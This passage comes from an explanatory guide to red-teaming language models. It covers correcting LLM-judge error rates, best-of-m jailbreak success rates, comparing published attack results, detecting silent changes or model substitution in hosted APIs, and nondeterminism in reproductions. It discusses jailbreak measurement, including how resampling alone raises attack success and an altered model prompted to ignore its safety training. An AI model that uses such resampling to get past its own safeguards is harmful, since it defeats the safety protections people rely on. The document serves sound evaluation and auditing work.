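Suppose a judge flags 5% of all replies, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable replies (invented numbers). The true failure rate is then (0.05 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. In 10,000 replies, the judge would catch about 105 of 116 real failures and wrongly flag about 395 of the 9,884 acceptable replies. Roughly four out of five flags would be false alarms, even though the judge is right about 96% of the time, because acceptable replies far outnumber failures.

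The bias can also go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the notation used here, the raw rate is too high when *p* is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *t*) and too low when *p* is above it. For the judge in the example, this threshold is about 29%, so the raw rate overstates how often rare failures happen and understates how often common ones do.

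A team has to estimate *t* and *f* by having people label a sample of replies and comparing their labels with the judge's. Suppose people find 200 acceptable replies, and the judge has flagged 8 of them. That gives *f* = 4%, with a Wilson interval from 2.0% to 7.7%. If *f* is 2.0%, the corrected failure rate is 3.4%. If *f* is 7.7%, the formula gives a negative number, which is treated as zero. The uncertainty in *f* alone therefore means that the corrected rate of 1.2% could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4%, before accounting for other sources of error.

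Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval. If *n* is the number of replies the judge graded, and people labelled *a* acceptable replies and *b* failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*a* + *p*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*b*] / (*t* − *f*)²

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more replies, which takes little effort. The other two shrink only with more human labels. When failures are rare, *p*² is tiny, so most of the labelling budget should go to acceptable replies, although testers may be more inclined to check the alarming ones. A poor judge makes the estimate much less certain because the denominator is small when *t* and *f* are close together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable in this case.

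A test usually has both repeated answers and judge errors, and a team can handle both by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 164 pairs. They then drew 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs from each paper together, drew new values for the judge's error rates, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A red team could do the same with prompts in place of papers.

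### How much judges disagree

The correction assumes that *t* and *f* are the same for the replies under test as for the labelled sample. Recent comparisons of judges cast doubt on this. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on the same replies and measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.232 for the whole panel and ranged from 0.033 to 0.668 for pairs of judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlations between judges and warns against treating any single judge's rate as the truth.

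Two judges can agree on most cases and still produce very different failure rates. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded 190 conversation turns and agreed on 83.7% of them, but GPT-4o counted 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request and GPT-5.2 counted only 4.7%. In all 14 cases where they disagreed about full compliance, GPT-4o counted it and GPT-5.2 did not, so the disagreements did not cancel out.

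Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than guessing. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on a Llama model's replies, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

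Judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use than these results suggest. The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The labels therefore provide little information about the failures StrongREJECT missed, but a lot about its false alarms. According to the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. A team that reports attack success should at least check a sample of its own flagged replies by hand, separately for each model and attack.

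### Mean scores and best-of-*m* scores

When a team samples *m* replies to a prompt, it can report the mean of the judge's scores or the highest score, called the best-of-*m* score. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses both in a transfer study of 20 models. The mean estimates what someone gets from a single attempt, while the best-of-*m* score estimates what they can get by trying *m* times and keeping the highest-scoring reply.

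A prompt's mean score and its best score can rank prompts in opposite orders. Suppose the judge scores harm from 0 to 1, and one prompt gets 0.3 on all ten attempts, while another gets 0 nine times and 1 once. The first has the higher mean (0.3 against 0.1), but the second has the higher best score (1 against 0.3). For a nuisance such as wrong emojis, the mean is usually more useful. For instructions that could help someone cause serious harm, a single full answer may be enough, so the best score matters more.

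False alarms affect best-of-*m* scores much more. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten acceptable replies 34% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 98% of the time. With a hundred replies per prompt, a model that never fails would therefore appear to fail on almost every prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

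### Comparing published attack success rates

News reports and system cards often compare attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test validly measures its own. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

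A well-known jailbreak paper by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established rival called GCG. The researchers generated one reply per request for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The figures may still reflect a real difference between the methods, but the comparison doesn't show how large it is.

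Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They took 160 requests from another study, added no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each from a small Llama 2 model at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that any new method with a best-of-*m* score should have to beat simple repetition. The experiments used old and small models, so the 83% may not carry over to current products, but sampling more replies still raises the chance of at least one success whenever a single reply has some chance of succeeding.

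A test can fail the second condition because its requests aren't really harmful, and a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Some of the 160 requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven and not in two.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a standard benchmark, with the same requests, settings and judge for every model, can still give misleading comparisons because the judge can make different mistakes on different models. In their example, two models both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good replies on the first model, against 90%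 and 30% on the second. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, two real judges ranked the same models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put them at 64% and 36%.

The argument doesn't apply to red teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists. For comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring, check that the requests are harmful under that definition, and report the judge's error rates for each model and method. They also found that it is often unclear from papers how the rates were computed, and that readers can seldom recompute them unless the original team logged every attempt.

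## Why outputs alone do not identify the cause

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot gives bad replies to 3% of emoji questions in March and 9% in June, and the tests are large enough to rule out chance. The provider may have retrained the model, rewritten the hidden system prompt, adjusted a filter or moved the service to other hardware. The tester would see the same rise in bad replies in each case. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that make it hard to trace such outputs to their cause: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

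### Three problems with closed models

A model's name may not always refer to the same model. Providers don't always announce updates, and they may not release them to all users at once. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o existed in three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. A provider could solve most of this by letting users select an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving credible assurances that it does both. The researchers know of no provider that does all of this. Testers who record the date and approximate version can at least tell when two results may come from different models.

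Outsiders can't tell which part of a product produced a behaviour, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. For example, the correct seahorse answers may have come from a web search. Routing makes this harder because one product may contain several models. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve the problem on a closed product, although a provider could help by hosting the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

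A reply leaves out most of what the model computed (the information-restriction problem). Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's predictions reflect what is physically possible. The model reads that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater to use instead, and it predicts what she filled it with. The researcher needs to compare the probabilities of "leaves", which is unusual but possible, and "water", which is impossible. A closed chatbot returns only the word it picked. Asking it for the probabilities doesn't help, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

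For a red team, missing probabilities mostly mean that rare failures take many samples to study. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 samples without a particular token to show that the model writes it less than once in 100,000 tries. With full access to the output probabilities, the tester could read the token's probability directly. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of whichever token the user chooses, though some APIs return the probabilities of a few top candidates.

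### What a closed model can still establish

The table gives the verdict of Michaelov and colleagues on six research aims.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check, such as a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, after solving versioning | Yes |
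| Compare models | Only in principle, after solving versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, after solving all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, because it may also take training data or code |

Tests of a closed model can prove that a behaviour is possible, despite all three problems. For example, a transcript might show ChatGPT offering a horse and then a fish as the seahorse emoji. OpenAI may have replaced the model since then, but the product gave that reply on that day. A web search or a filter may have contributed to the reply, but the claim is about the product as a whole. The reply is sufficient evidence without token probabilities.

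"ChatGPT did this" is a safe claim because it is narrow. Saying "GPT-5 does this" attributes the product's behavior to the model and assumes that it would happen again. Both claims also require the judge to be right about the reply. Once the provider retires the version, nobody can repeat the test, so readers have to trust the tester's log.

The verdict on measurement seems too strict for red teaming. A dated failure rate describes the product customers were using that week, which matters even if the product changes a month later. Michaelov and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that researchers could evaluate closed products as a whole if versions were stable. But the rate is a poor guide to next month's product unless versions are stable, and even then it wouldn't explain the failures.

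Researchers who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay a hosting company to run it for them. This solves the versioning problem only if the host doesn't change what it runs, and monitoring data suggest that hosts often do. The claim by Michaelov and colleagues that paid hosting also solves this problem therefore seems too generous.

### The prime-number test

The prime-number test that Michaelov and colleagues cite shows how easily people can misread a change in outputs. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among other tasks, to think step by step about whether numbers such as 17077 are prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly in March and 2.4% in June.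 Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

All 500 numbers were prime, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way. On their reading, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default guess had changed. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in expensive pre-training, from its behaviour, which providers regularly adjust by fine-tuning.

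Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it would score near 50% on a balanced set and near zero on a set of primes.

The choice of composites may explain why a score of 84.0% doesn't look equally bad. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that answers "prime" unless it finds a small factor would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score implies that it got about 70% of the easier composites right.

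In the revised results, GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, because it had stopped writing out steps. Asking for steps raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but only from 51.0% to 51.1% in June. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would explain several of the changes they found on other tasks.

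Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the steps involved real calculation even in March. In one answer, the model listed every divisor it needed to check for 19997 and wrote that none of them worked, but it showed no divisions. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. A balanced set of questions, which anyone with API access could have written, was enough to correct the first misreading. More answers of the same kind are unlikely to settle whether the model really checked the divisors, because that is a question about its internal computation.

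### Detecting a change from outside

In the prime-number test, OpenAI had labelled the two versions. Often a tester doesn't know whether there are two versions at all. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write this as a hypothesis test, where *θ*₀ stands for the model's parameters at the first visit and *θ*₁ for its parameters at a later one:

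H₀: *θ*₀ = *θ*₁ (the model has not changed)

H₁: *θ*₀ ≠ *θ*₁ (the model has changed)

The tester can't see the parameters, so in practice they test whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. The test can report a change when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change.

A permutation test is a simple way to decide whether to reject H₀. The tester measures how much the March replies differ from the June replies, then pools them, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference between those groups. Repeating the random split many times shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester rejects H₀ with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

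**Comparing output samples.** The simplest approach uses only the text. Chen and colleagues compared benchmark scores, which takes many queries and can miss changes that leave the scores alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the replies themselves. Their method counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character, and then computes:

difference = (average match within sample 1) + (average match within sample 2) − 2 × (average match between samples)

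If an API always answered "fish" in March and "horse" in June, replies from the same month would match perfectly and replies from different months would hardly match, so the difference in similarity would be large. If nothing had changed, the difference would be close to zero.

The method needs no special access, but it often misses small changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect quantization, which hosts may use to save money. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, about how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged model. They also measured large differences between instances of the same model, even from a reputable host.

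**Tracking token probabilities.** In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the top candidates. These values vary slightly between identical requests because each request shares a batch with other users' requests and may run on a different processor. To compare two periods, the researchers repeat the request in each, average each token's log probability, and compute the average absolute difference between the periods. They then use a permutation test to check whether that difference is larger than the usual variation.

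To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They report that the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. Across all the alterations it scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.670 for the output-sample method. Hourly monitoring for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the output-sample method. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and made much smaller changes to the weights.

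The main obstacle is access. OpenRouter is a gateway to models from many providers, and each of its endpoints is one model at one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a request, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make such tests more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

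The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They counted 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, and 34 in 31.5 years at the other providers, which mostly host open-weight models. The latter rate is about one change per endpoint per year. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but they had no independent record of real changes to check their results against. The results suggest that renting an open-weight model does not solve the versioning problem, so a researcher who wants a fixed model has to download it and keep a copy.

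**Using near-ties to detect changes.** In the 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity without log probabilities. A model gives each possible token a score *z*. At temperature *T*, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is:

exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)

If two tokens have equal scores, they are equally likely at any temperature. If a small update then raises one score by 0.05, that token becomes only about 5% more likely than the other at a temperature of 1, but about 148 times as likely at 0.01. At low temperature, a prompt on which two tokens tie for first place is therefore very sensitive to small updates. If one token is clearly ahead, the model picks it every time, and a small update makes no visible difference.

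Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and small variations between requests make them fairly common in practice. To find them, the researchers send random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They find at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then sample each prompt 50 times as a reference and 3 times at every later check.

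On a tied prompt, the model is equally likely to output either of two tokens. Three samples from one such prompt will all match 25% of the time, so an unchanged model would often seem to have settled on one token. With five tied prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is about 0.1%. In tests on nine open-weight models, this method scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best method using ordinary output samples scored 0.88 for $67.

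The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model with a different name. A red team that used the old name to access its stand-in model would have been experimenting on a different model without knowing it.

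If a provider claims to serve an open-weight model, a tester can compare the API with a trusted copy of that model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps, ranking the API's replies against the trusted copy's.

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each, and to a local copy of the model 100 times each.
2. Score every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens come, on average, using the logarithm of each position.
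3. For each prompt, find the API reply's percentile among the 100 local replies, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to fall at any percentile. If the percentiles cluster, the API is probably running something else. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and each is sent only once, a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and answer it with the real model.

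The researchers measured the test's average power as the share of replies from an altered model rose from none to all. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the altered model had a hidden system prompt to ignore its safety training, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for versions with 4-bit weights. It was only 0.049 for 8-bit versions of Google's Gemma and of a Mistral model, which the two other tests in the comparison also could not reliably detect.

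An 8-bit version that passes every test is probably as good as the original for red teaming common failures. But rare failures may depend on prompts where the model is close to choosing a different token, and the work on tied tokens shows that tiny changes in the weights can alter the reply in such cases. A red team would learn little about these cases from a test on ordinary chat prompts.

Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial hosts. Copies of a small Llama model at Nebius and Novita failed the comparison in 96% and 99% of trials, while the same weights on a different local processor failed in 9%. This fits the monitoring results. A published failure rate for an open-weight model should therefore name the host. The test can't be used on GPT or Claude, because nobody outside the companies that make them has a reference copy.

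### Why honest providers set off alarms

Some alarms come from trivial differences. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the output-sample method flagged a hosted Mistral model in every trial. The host's API left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the method flagged the model in 21% of trials.

The engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text, is another source of differences. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference program on five open-weight models and four benchmarks. To isolate the engine's effect, they ran everything on their own machines, where they could hold the other conditions fixed. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the engine can change a model's outputs even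 when the weights and sampling settings are the same.

Hosts choose different temperatures, rules for cutting off unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. These choices change the outputs even when a host is running the advertised model, so a test that compares the host with a single reference set-up will raise false alarms. *API-TAIL*, a paper by Mei and colleagues from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead uses a composite null hypothesis, that the replies could have come from the advertised model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

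The test is meant to catch hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It relies on honest settings tending to shift all the replies together, while a substitute model produces individual outliers. The tester measures how improbable each reply is under a local copy of the advertised model, compared with what is typical for text the model generates itself. The tester then finds the single temperature that best centres these scores across the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Finally, the tester counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, and flags the host if the count exceeds what the most extreme legitimate set-up would usually produce. For short replies from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, that limit was 7 out of 200.

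On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases where a substitute answered a tenth of the requests. It did worst with the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform, which it almost never detected in long replies. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the earlier output-sample and rank-based tests to tolerate the same honest settings, both had zero power against the main substitutes in short replies. Mei and colleagues developed the competing method, and their adapted tests differ somewhat from the originals, but the comparison shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it has to tolerate normal variation.

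Deciding which settings count as honest is partly a judgement. When the researchers left penalties out of their list of honest settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of trials. The list also left out any system prompt a host adds, other than a default one, and the test flagged a host that openly adds its own prompt in 79% of trials with short replies and 99% with long ones. Hosts that had compressed the weights to 4 bits usually passed the test when replies were short.

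A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, so it could cut short a loop of wrong emojis without any change to the weights. A customer checking whether the host is cheating could reasonably treat an alarm about that penalty as false, but a red team measuring how often the loop occurs would find the alarm useful. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because any such change can make results impossible to reproduce.

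### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't establish that the model's parameters have changed, because a new system prompt can change the replies without changing the parameters. In 2025, modified system prompts altered the behaviour of xAI's Grok on X three times. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Chauvin and colleagues cite both as examples of what monitoring should catch. A detector could have reacted to either, but its reading would not have shown whether the cause was a bad system prompt, a faulty server or a newly trained model.

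Sometimes the pattern of changes hints at the cause. At one host, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had altered the tokenizer. More often, only the provider can explain what happened. In the log-probability study, four providers were asked about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

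Fingerprinting can narrow the possibilities by matching an API's replies to those of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it on unofficial resellers of AI models in *Real Money, Fake Models*. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its replies matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A red team that bought its access there would have attributed GLM's failures to OpenAI. But fingerprinting methods are designed to ignore small changes so that they can recognise a model after minor updates, which means they can't show which update changed a failure rate.

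For a red team, the absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the product hasn't changed. If a provider adds a filter for questions about biology, the reply to the letter "x" will probably stay the same. The tester would notice the filter only by repeating questions that come close to triggering it. When an alarm goes off, the tester has to rerun the prompts that produced the original failure to see whether it still occurs at the same rate. To find out which component affects the failure, the tester needs deeper access to the product or a stand-in whose components the tester can change one at a time.

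## Building a controlled reproduction

After testing the product, a red team has a shortened input, a precise definition of the failure and an estimate of how often it happens. It can now replace the product with a downloaded open-weight model and run the same input, and nothing should change unless the researchers change it. This only works if they know exactly what they are running, because two people can download the same model and measure different failure rates if one uses compressed weights or a different chat format.

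### What to fix and record

The record has to cover everything that can affect the reply.

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Source, version and a checksum of every file | The developer replaces a file but keeps its name |
| Tokenizer | Version and checksum | The same text splits into different tokens |
| Chat template | The template and the exact text it produces | The model gets an unfamiliar format |
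| System prompt | Full wording, including anything the software adds | A default prompt changes the behaviour unnoticed |
| Numerical precision | Format of the weights and of the calculations | Rounding changes which token wins |
| Inference software | Engine, version, type and number of GPUs, batch size | The same weights give different replies |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, cut-offs, penalties, length limit, reasoning effort | A short limit ends the reply before the failure |
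| Random seed | The seed for each run | Nobody can repeat the same random draws |
| Tools and documents | Tool versions, every tool's output, copies of retrieved pages | A web page changes between two runs |

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file. If a single byte of the file changes, the string almost certainly changes too. So two teams can confirm they have the same weights by comparing checksums instead of hundreds of gigabytes of data.

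It is easy to overlook the chat template, which inserts markers showing where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. The model needs these markers because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers train each chat model on a particular template, and with the wrong one the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. It may also refuse less often, because it learned to refuse within the usual format. Some templates add a default system prompt or the current date without warning. The simplest precaution is to save the exact tokens that reach the model, since they show the combined effect of the tokenizer, the template and the system prompt.

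Even a short instruction can change the results. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran maths tests on this Chinese open-weight model using the developer's prompt, which specified the answer format. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

The record should also include changes to the judge. The developer's notes for a later model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), list the agent software version, decoding settings, length limits and number of runs for one benchmark. They also state that the evaluators removed an automatic check for cheating because it raised false alarms.

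When the target is a closed product, researchers have to guess many of its settings. They can try several plausible system prompts and temperatures on the open-weight stand-in to see whether the failure persists. If the failure appears only at one unusual temperature, it is a poor starting point for explaining what ordinary customers see.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

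Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that a model often gives different replies to the same input even at temperature zero, where it always picks the token with the highest score. The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

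The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers that adding them in a different order can slightly change a token's score.

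Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the many threads that a GPU runs in parallel, whose timing can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab attributes the changes to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would return the same replies if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but an individual user can't arrange that.

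These tiny differences can change which word the model writes when two tokens are nearly tied. Such near-ties also make some prompts useful for detecting changes in an API. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once the model writes a different word, the rest of the reply builds on it.

A few identical replies don't prove that a set-up is repeatable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt on a small Qwen model at temperature zero, alone and in four different batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the reply changed at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the reply from the prompt run alone. A tester who had skipped the batch of 8 would have seen no variation, though a single prompt can't show how often batching changes a reply.

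Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The test has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Models that reason at length varied more than the others, probably because a long reply contains more near-ties and gives an early difference more time to grow.

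Higher precision removes most of this variation. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation for that model fell to zero on the competition test and to 0.12 points on the larger set. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits. The order of addition still varies at higher precision, but it is much less likely to change a token.

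Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. The new kernels are slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of them, compared with 26 seconds with standard software. For a small experiment, it may be easier to run one request at a time on the same machine with the same software. Neither approach guarantees identical replies on a different type of GPU.

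At temperatures above zero, researchers also have to fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes fixing the seed from fixing the arithmetic. Reusing a seed repeats the draws, but if differences in the arithmetic shift the probabilities slightly, the same draw can select a different token.

Exact repeatability is most useful for testing the effect of changing one part of a set-up. If everything else is fixed and the reply changes, the edit caused it. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, even an extra space can change which one the model picks, so one changed reply doesn't prove that the edited sentence matters, and researchers still need to compare failure rates over many prompts. Yuan and colleagues recommend measuring those rates with random sampling, repeated runs and error bars if there is enough computing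 power. A red team also has to save its judge's verdicts, because the same judge may grade the same reply differently next month. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model-based judging among the practices that rely on the false assumption that outputs are repeatable at temperature zero.

### Four grades of reproduction

When researchers write that they "reproduced" a failure, they can mean four different things.

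| Grade | What has to match | Example with the missing emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | Every token of the reply | The stand-in prints the same wrong emojis in the same order |
| Similar failure rate | The share of failures, within a margin chosen beforehand | Both models fail on about 3% of emoji questions |
| Same kind of failure | The written definition of the failure | Both print three or more wrong emojis, but at different rates |
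| Same cause | The effect of changing the proposed cause | Removing the cause stops the wrong emojis in both models |

Two teams that run the same weights can realistically aim for identical output, and comparing their outputs is a good way to check an installation. A match between unrelated models means less, partly because many models refuse requests in almost the same words.

Showing that two failure rates are similar takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose the product fails on 6 of 200 prompts and the stand-in on 9 of 200 (invented numbers). The difference of 1.5 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.2 to 5.2 points, so the stand-in might fail more than twice as often as the product. To claim that the rates are similar, a team has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval fits inside it.

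An unrelated stand-in model often reproduces only the same kind of failure, and the cause may differ. For example, one model may print wrong emojis because no token matches its internal vector, while another may print them because it copies conversations from its training data in which people corrected themselves. If the product is closed, researchers can check whether its failure has the same cause as the stand-in's only by testing predictions about its replies.

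A reproduction that meets a higher grade doesn't necessarily meet the lower ones. A stand-in without the product's filter can fail for the same reason as the product but ten times as often. A stand-in can also match the product's failure rate while failing for a different reason.

### Which component prevents the failure

If a failure is common on the bare stand-in and rare on the product, something around the product's model may be preventing it. Suppose the provider's system prompt tells the model to admit when an emoji doesn't exist, and an output filter blocks replies with a string of wrong emojis. Researchers can build their own versions of both and switch them on and off around the stand-in. They send the same 200 prompts under each of the four conditions and get these failure rates (invented, like all the numbers in this experiment):

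| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt off | 40% | 4% |
| System prompt on | 36% | 3% |

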